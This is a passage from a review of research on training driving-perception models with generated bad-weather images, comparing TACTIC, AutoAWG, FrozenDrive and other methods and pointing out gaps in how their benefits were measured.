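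TACTIC does search for bad weather, but its pictures helped the model no more than extra training did. That isn't surprising, since the test photographs mostly show clear streets, where training on snow helps little. Some of the pictures were also faulty. Attaoui and colleagues found no visible cars in TACTIC's rain and daytime snow pictures, on which the original model's median score was about 0.1. Training on such pictures would teach a model to mark cars that aren't there. It is unclear how many pictures were faulty, because rain and daytime snow were two of TACTIC's five conditions, yet the paper's overall figures put only 5% of TACTIC's pictures below 0.69.

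The video generator *AutoAWG* does more to keep cars in place. It guides a diffusion model with a distance map of the scene, a rough sketch, and detailed outlines of vehicles, people and signs. Its ablation tests show a trade-off between changing the weather and keeping objects detectable. With the distance map alone, an automatic check recognised the requested weather in every frame, but an object detector scored only 52 out of 100. Detailed outlines of everything raised the detection score to 65, but only 56% of frames passed the weather check. With the full method, 95% of frames passed and the detection score was 66.

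Adding *AutoAWG*'s frames to the nuScenes training data raised a 3D object detector's mean average precision on real footage from 35.5 to 37.5. The paper doesn't compare this with longer training or with adding the same number of ordinary frames. It also doesn't break the gain down by weather, which matters because the detector scored only 18 on night footage before retraining. The added frames showed sun, rain and night, to match the test footage, so the result is no evidence about the generator's fog or snow.

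*FrozenDrive* (2026) uses a design that could answer this question more directly. It separates its data into night, rain and normal conditions, creates rainy or night versions of the normal pictures, and trains the same driving model on each version. Because the conditions are separate, real rain and real night can each be used as a test. The paper also compares its generator with handmade filters and two other generators.

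*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) provides the most direct evidence. It used a simulator to picture the same drive in clear and bad weather, trained a translation network on the matched pictures, and applied the network to real clear photographs from ACDC. A model trained on the clear and generated pictures scored 78.57% on ACDC's real fog, rain, snow and night photographs, though it had not trained on any real bad weather. The score is the average overlap across all types of object and surface.

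This was better than the same model's result before the extra training. Some of the improvement may have come from ACDC's clear photographs, which belong to the same collection as the test pictures. Comparing the model with one trained on those clear photographs alone would isolate what the generated weather added.

Training on generated weather doesn't always help. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) describes work by Rothmeier and colleagues, who used the image generator Midjourney to create whole driving scenes in bad weather. Training on these scenes improved detection in real bad weather, whereas overlaying weather effects on existing pictures helped little and sometimes made the detector worse. The original labels still fit an overlaid picture, but the overlay may leave out the dimmer light, wet surfaces and lost contrast of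 real rain. A model can then learn to ignore the drawn streaks without getting better at detecting objects in real rain.
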